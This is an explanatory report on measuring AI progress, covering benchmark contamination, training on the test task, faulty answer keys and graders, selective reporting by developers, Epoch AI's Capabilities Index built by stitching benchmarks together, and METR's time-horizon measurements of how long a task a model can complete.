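| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems in GSM1k at almost every size, but models at or near the frontier did not. Mistral's largest model was the exception in its family. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone, and thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. Even Phi-2 solved half of GSM1k, so it had not simply memorised answers.

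Frontier models showed no clear sign of inflated scores, but their scores could still be inflated by a few points, though not by 8. Chance alone could shift the gap between GPT-4's scores on the old and new problems by a point or two. The gap also depends on the prompt: with the alternative prompt, the April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.5 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the May version scored 1.4 points higher.

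Memorised questions do not explain all of the drops in score. Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have taught it GSM8K-like reasoning without using the problems themselves, for example by training it on artificial data.

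Later evidence from a harder test is less comforting. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that engineers screened for OpenAI in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question three newer models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

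OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the problem did not specify, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. Some of the other solutions may have been good guesses, but if the model solved all 31 from memory, memory added 6 points to its score, as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months.

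GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified probably differ because memorization helps more on SWE-bench Verified. A strong model can solve a grade-school math problem it has never seen, but even a strong model can't deduce a name that a coding task requires and doesn't state.

### Training on the format of the test

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training the model on the same kind of task, which is legitimate and often useful. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked how much of the recent progress on MMLU and GSM8K came from such training.

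They took 56 base models, meaning models that developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split these at November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding questions and answers to the main training data, and fitted

score = g + a · max(0, log(compute) − t) + L · N.

Here g is the score from guessing, t is the amount of training compute (on a log scale) below which models only guess, and a is the gain in score for each step above t on that scale. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so L is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. L was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

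Then they trained every model, old and new, on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead shrank to 0.5 points on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

The 600,000 worked problems used for GSM8K could teach a good deal of arithmetic, so the older models may have caught up by learning the subject. That explanation is much weaker for MMLU, because the newer models' lead also disappeared without any extra training. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the options and had each model rate the probability of each answer, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3, newer models no longer did significantly better. They also rewrote ARC and HellaSwag, two tests on which newer models had no lead,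 as MMLU-style multiple choice, and a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared. The newer models were better at picking a letter from a list but did not know noticeably more.

They also compared the best score available at each level of compute before and after November 2023. When all models were given the same training on the test task, the improvement shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Training on the test task makes progress look much faster, at least for models of up to 70 billion parameters at equal compute. The frontier may still have advanced, because frontier developers were also using more compute, and scores rose with compute even after the adjustment.

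*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning tests. It compares base models with versions that had received further training, which scored 27 points higher on average. The average gap nearly vanished after reinforcement learning was used to familiarise all the models with the task. But models that had learned from the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so some reasoning training does add ability that familiarity can't explain.

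### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

The faulty questions in MMLU make progress near its ceiling look slower than it is. Researchers found them by rechecking a sample of the test, called MMLU-Redux, by hand. Such faults are not unusual. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

Programming benchmarks use a program that runs the model's code instead of an answer key, and that program can also be wrong. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected working fixes that weren't written in one specific way. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

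That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. If models failed all of them and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% would then mean that models had gone from failing 10% of the sound problems to failing 3%, a large improvement that looks like stagnation in the raw scores. But GPT-5.2 had solved some nearly impossible tasks, apparently with help from memory, so part of the rise may not have been improvement. Faulty tests make progress look smaller and contamination makes it look larger, and the two effects can't be separated using the score alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

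OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after judging about 30% of the new test's 731 public tasks to be broken. AI-assisted review put the share at 27%, and human engineers put it at 34%. Yet the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By either count, 80.3% is more than they could have scored on the sound tasks alone, so they must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% of the test. Some broken tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes, which makes models look better than they are. Faulty grading can therefore bias the trend in either direction, and readers need to know which kind of fault is more common.

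### Selective reporting

Developers choose which results to publish and which to emphasize. Google published both MMLU scores for Gemini Ultra but led with the one that beat GPT-4. In its Gemini report, Google also wrote that Gemini Ultra's 94.4% on GSM8K beat a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique". According to the report's own table, Gemini Ultra's score came from a vote among 32 answers, while GPT-4 had been trained on the task and was given five worked examples in its prompt.

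Google sometimes chose not to report its most flattering results. It left out results on the LAMBADA test because of leaked data. On HellaSwag, it published a score of 87.8% for Gemini Ultra, well below GPT-4's 95.3%, although it had found that a hundred extra training steps on related web pages raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%.

Epoch AI checked for inflated scores more directly by rerunning GPQA on leading models. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI got 84.5%. None of the developers' figures that Epoch AI tested differed significantly from its own, which is decent evidence against gross inflation. However, the standard error for GPT-5 was 2.2 points, so the check would miss an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points. It also can't detect whether a developer left out a test on which its model did badly.

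The effect of selective reporting is harder to estimate for a trend than for a single comparison. If every developer inflated its model's score by the same 3 points, each score would be too high but the yearly gain would be unchanged. Selective reporting makes progress look faster only if the inflation grows over time, for instance because newer models come with more settings to choose from, and nobody has measured that growth well.

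### A worked correction

Google's scores on GSM8K can be roughly corrected for two of these effects. PaLM scored 56.5% in April 2022 with one answer per problem, and Gemini Ultra scored 94.4% in December 2023 with a vote among 32 answers per problem. Before correction, the gain is 37.9 points in 20 months, or about 23 points a year.

The first step is to remove the effect of voting by comparing Gemini Ultra's score with PaLM's voted score of 74.4%. Subtracting PaLM's 18-point benefit from Gemini Ultra's score would be cruder, because voting helps less when a model already gets nearly everything right. PaLM had 40 votes to Gemini Ultra's 32, but this should matter little. With this comparison, the gain falls to 20 points, or 12 a year.

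The next adjustment is for contamination. The GSM1k study did not include Gemini Ultra, but it did include Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose largest drop with either prompt was 3.5 points. Subtracting 3.5 points from Gemini Ultra's score and nothing from PaLM's gives a pessimistic estimate of the gain of 16.5 points, or 10 a year.

| PaLM to Gemini Ultra on GSM8K | Points per year | Logits per year |
|---|---|---|
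| As published | 23 | 1.5 |
| Both with voting | 12 | 1.1 |
| Both with voting, less 3.5 points for contamination | 10 | 0.7 |

The corrected rate is 10 to 12 points a year, about half the published rate. Measured in logits, it is between half and two thirds of the published rate.

Adjusting for training on the test task could shrink the remaining 20-point gain further. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced the 19-point lead to such training, but they measured it on much smaller models at equal compute, and on single answers rather than votes, so subtracting it here would be a guess.

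## Putting successive benchmarks on one scale

By March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, so tracking later models required a harder mathematics test. One candidate is the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME, the competition OpenAI used to test o1. In data that Epoch AI published with its index, GPT-4 scores 1% on the Mock AIME and o1 scores 73%. A chart that follows GSM8K up to GPT-4 and then switches to the Mock AIME would fall from 92% to 73% by December 2024, although o1 is far better at mathematics than GPT-4.

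Adding a constant to the newer scores doesn't fix the chart, because the gap between the two tests differs by model. GPT-4 scores 91 points lower on the new test than on the old one, GPT-4o mini 84 points lower, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 79 points lower. With 91 points added, o1 would score 164%.

Those three models can connect the tests because they took both. If a model is equally capable whichever test it takes, its two scores show how much harder the second test is. Only five models in the data took both GSM8K and the Mock AIME. None took both GSM8K and FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, but dozens took both the Mock AIME and FrontierMath, so the Mock AIME can connect the other two. Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. They use item response theory, which estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

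### A link through one shared model

In an invented example, model X took only an old test and scored 50%. Model Y scored 80% on the old test and 20% on a new one. Model Z took only the new test and scored 80%. A chart joining these percentages would run 50, 80, 80 if it used Y's old score, showing no progress from Y to Z, or 50, 20, 80 if it used Y's new score, showing a collapse followed by a recovery.

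The S-curve gives a better answer in its reversed form, logit(score) = α(C − D), where C is capability, D is difficulty and α is slope. We can set the old test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, since these choices only define the scale. X's capability is then logit(0.5) = 0, and Y's is logit(0.8) = 1.39. On the new test, Y's logit is −1.39. If that test also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 1.39 above Y's capability, or 2.77. Z's logit on the new test is 1.39, so Z's capability is 2.77 + 1.39 = 4.16.

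X and Z are now on the same scale without having been scored on the same test. But the new test's slope was a guess, and a slope of 2 fits the four scores just as well.

| | New test has slope 1 | New test has slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the new test | 2.77 | 2.08 |
| Capability of X | 0 | 0 |
| Capability of Y | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Capability of Z | 4.16 | 2.77 |
| Gain from X to Y | 1.39 | 1.39 |
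| Gain from Y to Z | 2.77 | 1.39 |

Progress doubled from one step to the next if the slope is 1, while each step brought the same amount of progress if the slope is 2. A second model that took both tests would distinguish between these slopes. For example, if model W scored 90% on the old test, it should score 36% on the new one with a slope of 1 and 56% with a slope of 2.

One model that has taken both tests is enough to locate the new test on the scale, but at least two are needed to work out how far to stretch its scores. The models' scores also need to be well away from 0% and 100%. The five models that link GSM8K to the Mock AIME do not meet this condition well, since they scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on the Mock AIME.

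### Fitting 38 benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 needed to cover every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself, using the same set-up for every model. The rest came from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models.

Each model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, calculates the scores that these values predict, and adjusts them to make this sum as small as possible:

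Σ (score of model m on benchmark b − σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)))².

The sum includes every model-benchmark pair that has a score. The method is ordinary least-squares fitting with an S-curve in place of a straight line. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or its units. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

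The fit doesn't use release dates or the computing power spent on training, so it doesn't assume steady growth. A method that assumed steady growth would be likely to find it. The estimated capabilities of the record-setting models still rose roughly in a straight line.

Unlike true item response theory, the method uses each model's average score on a benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions, which are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two halves would therefore double its influence, even though the underlying answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues also think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high. Few models do well on those tests yet, so most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve.

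### The rate and the size of familiar jumps

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart well-known models are on the scale.

| Model | Released | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
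| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

Ho and colleagues suggest using the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as a yardstick. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, at 2.16, was about half that gap above GPT-4. At 0.55 units a year, an improvement the size of the full gap takes a little under two years.

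The real one took 29 months, or only 0.44 units a year. A line through all the record-setting models need not match a line between two of them, but the choice of starting date probably also contributes to the difference. The headline rate uses only data from 2023 onwards. Without the 2022 models, Meta's LLaMA models of February 2023 have no stronger predecessors and can count as records, which puts a low point at the start of the line and makes it steeper. In the longer dataset behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-3.5, from 2022, scores almost 10 ECI points above the largest of those LLaMA models.

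When Ho and colleagues restored the earlier data, their estimated rate fell to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. This interval barely overlaps with the previous one, although they describe the findings as similar overall. For 2020 to 2024, the lower estimate deserves at least as much weight, even though it depends on much sparser data.

The longer fit puts text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3, at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. By this measure, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that users saw the second jump in smaller steps, through many notable releases that included GPT-4o and o3. They also warn that the estimates for the earliest models are especially unreliable.

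The estimated rate since 2023 is fairly stable. Dropping random groups of benchmarks 100 times gave a median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64. Replacing WinoGrande with another reference test changed the estimates very little. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve did, so the scores don't show that the S-curve is the right shape.

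Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had inflated their models' estimated capabilities by concentrating on particular tests. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that major developers had reported and from benchmarks that none of them had reported. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, a little over a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

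### How the Epoch Capabilities Index rescales this

The ECI uses the same curve in more readable units. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet).

The two models are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale in the table above, so one of those units equals about 24 ECI points. Their estimate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for reasoning models and well above the 6 it finds for other models. The longer fit's 0.42 units a year is roughly 10 points a year.

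The conversion is only approximate, because the index now uses a larger dataset and a different fitting method. It covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, and it raises the scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions. For the first version of FrontierMath, that share was 43% on the three easier tiers. These corrections account for the floor and ceiling effects that the plain S-curve leaves out.

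Other choices in the index still affect comparability. If a model has scores at several levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest one on each benchmark. That suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it gives models with more settings, which are mostly recent, more chances at a high score. The older tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, also rely on scores reported by developers, while many of the newer ones have scores from Epoch AI or independent leaderboards. The lower part of the scale therefore depends more on developers' own figures.

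Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit in place of least squares. A program draws thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores, rather than looking for one best set. A model's ECI is its average capability across those sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Each benchmark also has its own noise level, so an erratic test has less influence than a consistent one.

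The estimated slopes make logits on different tests comparable. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. The gain in logits is the same on both tests, but it represents more than two and a half times as much progress on WeirdML.

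ECI values have no meaning by themselves. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this holds only if the S-curve is right. New data can also change all the values. At high reasoning effort, o3 scored 144.3 in the index's early data and 146.8 in a table from the end of 2025. Part of the change came from the reference point, since 150 first stood for GPT-5 at medium effort and later for GPT-5 at high effort. Anyone calculating a rate should take all the values from the same version of the index.

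### The thin record before 2023

The standard index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores. To study whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI relaxed that rule and included some older models with only three scores, though every model it placed at the frontier had at least four. It still found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, and it started the series in December 2021. The series therefore has no value for GPT-3 and doesn't cover the first year and a half after its release.

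| Model | Released | ECI | Interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 | 27 |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0 to 111.7 | 32 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9 to 118.8 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 18 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 | 4 |

Gopher was a large model from DeepMind, and InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Their intervals are several times as wide as o1's because Gopher and InstructGPT have few scores and are far down the scale from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI defines the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those values have no uncertainty, and every other interval shows how well the scores determine a model's position relative to them. A small error in the slopes of the old tests matters little near 130 but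 builds up further down the scale.

The gain from Gopher to GPT-4 is 22 points in 15 months. If we take opposite ends of the two models' intervals, the gain could be as small as 5 points or as large as 50. The true range is probably narrower, because an error in the old tests would tend to shift both models' scores in the same direction. Still, a rate of improvement based on these estimates could easily be wrong by half. Epoch AI advises caution with individual estimates from before 2023, although it says its conclusions about the trend don't change much without them.

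### How firm the links are

Costa tested two links directly, by taking the systems that had results on both an old test and a new one and fitting

g(new score) = a + β · g(old score) + error,

where g is the scale on which one chooses to express the scores. If β is 1, adding a constant is enough to turn old scores into new ones. If β is 1.2, each step on the old test corresponds to a step 20% larger on the new one.

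The first link connects MMLU to MMLU-Pro, a harder version with different questions and more demanding reasoning. The second connects two versions of the task set METR uses to measure time horizons.

| Link | Shared systems | Scale | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | Percentage correct | 1.31 |
| | | Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |
| | | Logit | 0.98 |
| | | Probit | 1.04 |
| METR's first task suite to its second | 7 | Logarithm of the time horizon | 1.21 |

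Depending on how the scores are transformed, results from the same six systems suggest that MMLU-Pro needs no stretching, stretching by about a third, or doubling. The logit and probit agree, which is unsurprising because the probit is a close relative of the logit that uses the normal bell curve. Both are natural choices for scores with a floor and a ceiling, but Costa points out that this doesn't make either uniquely correct.

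In the stitching model, the logit is α_old(C − D_old) on the old test and α_new(C − D_new) on the new one. Eliminating C gives β = α_new / α_old, the ratio of the two slopes. A β of 0.98 therefore means that MMLU and MMLU-Pro have nearly the same slope, so a gain of one logit represents about the same progress on either test. This is encouraging for Ho and colleagues' approach, but the 95% interval for β runs from 0.79 to 1.16.

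METR's two suites don't match as well. A β of 1.21 means that when the horizon doubles on the first suite, it grows about 2.3 times on the second. If that held for tasks of every length, a doubling time of 200 days on the first suite would become about 166 days on the second. The interval, 1.02 to 1.39, only just excludes 1, but leaving out any one of the seven systems still gave a β of at least 1.13. Costa's simple regression also treats the old results as exact, and errors in them would tend to make β too low.

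These samples can reveal only large distortions. Costa calculates that six or seven shared systems give an 80% chance of detecting a departure of about 25% from β = 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take 23 shared systems for the MMLU link and 31 for METR's. These estimates hold if the new systems' scores on the old test are spread the same way as those of the existing systems. Fewer could be enough if the systems were chosen to cover the whole range from weak to strong.

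Ho and colleagues use many links at once, so an error in one distorts the scale less than it would in a simple chain. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale from 4,605 scores to estimate how fast the price of AI of a given quality had fallen. Ten benchmarks with scores from both before and after mid-2024 linked the two periods on that scale. Six of them behaved differently for older and newer models in a way that contamination could explain.

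Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but it did change the spacing between them. Under two of Zhu's three methods of allowing for measurement error, the part of the price fall that came from rising capability shrank to about half. Under the third, the change was smaller and may have been zero.

A rate of progress depends on spacing in the same way, so the ECI must do more than rank models in a sensible order. Ho and colleagues tested it by dropping random benchmarks, but this might not reveal this kind of problem, because it removes sound and suspect benchmarks alike. Zhu's result is about prices and can't be used directly to correct the ECI, but it suggests that the published intervals are too narrow.

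### Is one number enough?

The stitching model rates each AI model's capability with a single number, which treats skill at code and skill at geography as the same thing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and examine how much it matters. Their fit accounts for 86% of the variation in scores overall, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Within individual benchmarks, it accounts for an average of 71% of the variation for those with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

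Among the largest errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. This pattern suggests that Anthropic put more effort into code and Google into images, though Ho and colleagues call the evidence weak.

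Greg Burnham looked for such patterns systematically in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and of similar size, so a model with a high value tends to do well on all the tests.

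The second component was high for models that were good at operating computers and office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. But the method may understate such differences, because Burnham filled gaps in the data with the scores of similar models.

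Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. One deep ability may lie behind all the tests, so that improving it raises every score. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If developers are improving each ability separately, a rising index is weaker evidence of how fast models are improving at tasks that nobody has trained them to do.

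Krakauer asked whether the common factor has weakened over time. Across 19 models scored on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. He then dropped GPQA and split the models into four periods.

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
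| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Four models are far too few to establish the apparent peak and decline, as Krakauer says himself. With three models there can be at most two components, so the first must account for at least half the variation whatever the scores are. A plausible explanation for the pattern is that developers at first made models better at everything by making them bigger, and then reasoning training raised mathematics scores much more than general knowledge scores. MMLU and GSM8K were also close to saturation by late 2024, so the remaining differences between models were mostly noise, which also weakens the common factor.

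*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, is the most direct challenge to using a single number. It rates each model on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. It predicted each score from the others far better than a version with a single ability did. This advantage probably comes partly from including people as test-takers. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions hard, while many models are the opposite, and no single scale can represent both patterns. This is a serious problem for comparing AI with people, but a smaller one for comparing models with each other.

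Estimating four abilities also takes more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The team had to add a rule that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and a preference for results in which each new model in a series improves on the last. The second assumption is reasonable, but it makes the results a poor basis for measuring whether and how fast models improved.

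A single number is a defensible simplification for measuring the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both and found a median correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Including models from different years inflates these correlations, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test. But that shared rise is what a measure of pace needs to capture. Differences between developers' models matter more when choosing one for a particular job, and Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity for that purpose.

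A single number is also useful for predicting results outside the index. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, which they hadn't used to fit the scores. They estimated the relationship on about 60% of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA alone accounted for 75%, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Epoch AI has since added METR's horizons to the ECI's inputs, so anyone repeating the check on the current index would first have to remove them.

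## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Unlike ECI points, hours of work have an everyday meaning, so Kwa and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time it takes a human, instead of estimating it from the scores of many models. They then had to estimate only the models' abilities, so they could calculate one model's result without knowing how any other model did.

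### Timing people, then fitting a curve

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a Python script that converts data between two formats (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Write a fast program for a graphics chip that computes running totals |

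METR paid contractors with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the longer tasks, and offered bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Its own staff did the SWAA tasks, using a program that could time answers of a second or two. The team used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

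Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the team counted every attempt as a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, a pass meant matching the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

The last step was to fit a logistic curve to each model's passes and fails:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β is the slope and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. The fitting program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n.

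### A worked reading for GPT-4

On the original suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on this suite at roughly 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The formula uses these two numbers to predict GPT-4's success rate at any task length.

| Task length for a person | log₂ h − log₂ t | Predicted success |
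|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 6.75 | 98% |
| 1 minute | 2.43 | 81% |
| 5.4 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1 hour | −3.47 | 11% |
| 8 hours | −6.47 | 2% |

GPT-4's slope may differ from the average, but the predictions are close to its actual results. It succeeded in 98% of its attempts at SWAA tasks, 23% at HCAST tasks and none at RE-Bench tasks.

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. GPT-4's predicted success rate is 80% on tasks of about 1.1 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

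A model's 50% horizon mostly reflects how many of the tasks around that length it can do, and much less how often it succeeds when it tries the same task again. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at how it did on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and got mixed results on the rest.

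### The horizons of 2020 to 2024

The table gives results from the original suite. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 minutes |
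| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |

METR dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, when OpenAI released early models of that series, rather than to the launch of ChatGPT.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, from GPT-2 to o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The horizon therefore grows about 3.4-fold a year. Comparing only the two ends of the 2020 to 2024 period gives nearly the same rate. From GPT-3 to o1, the horizon grew about 260-fold, which is eight doublings in four and a half years, or one every 205 days.

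The individual horizons are much less certain than the slope. The interval for GPT-4, for example, runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. But if the suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises together, and the doubling time hardly changes.

The only models in the trend before 2023 are GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and only two of them came out after 2019. METR tested stand-ins for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The GPT-3 stand-in passed 65% of attempts at the SWAA tasks and none at the longer ones. The GPT-3.5 stand-in passed 95% at SWAA and 1% at HCAST, so its horizon of 36 seconds falls between the longest SWAA task and the shortest HCAST task, where the suite has no tasks. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's scaffold, so METR assigned it a zero on every task outside SWAA.

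The team wrote the SWAA tasks because the trend was unstable without them. On the longer tasks alone, the horizon doubled about every six months across models from 2023 and 2024, but about every three months across only the 2024 models. With two models from 2025 added, the doubling time on the longer tasks is 172 days. That is about 20% faster than the full trend, but the difference is within the margin of error. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the two rates were within 11% of each other.

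The short and long tasks were also timed differently. The SWAA timer excluded time spent reading the general instructions. When METR watched recordings of its contractors on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, it found that they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If SWAA times included similar overhead, the early models' horizons would be longer and the growth since then would look slower.

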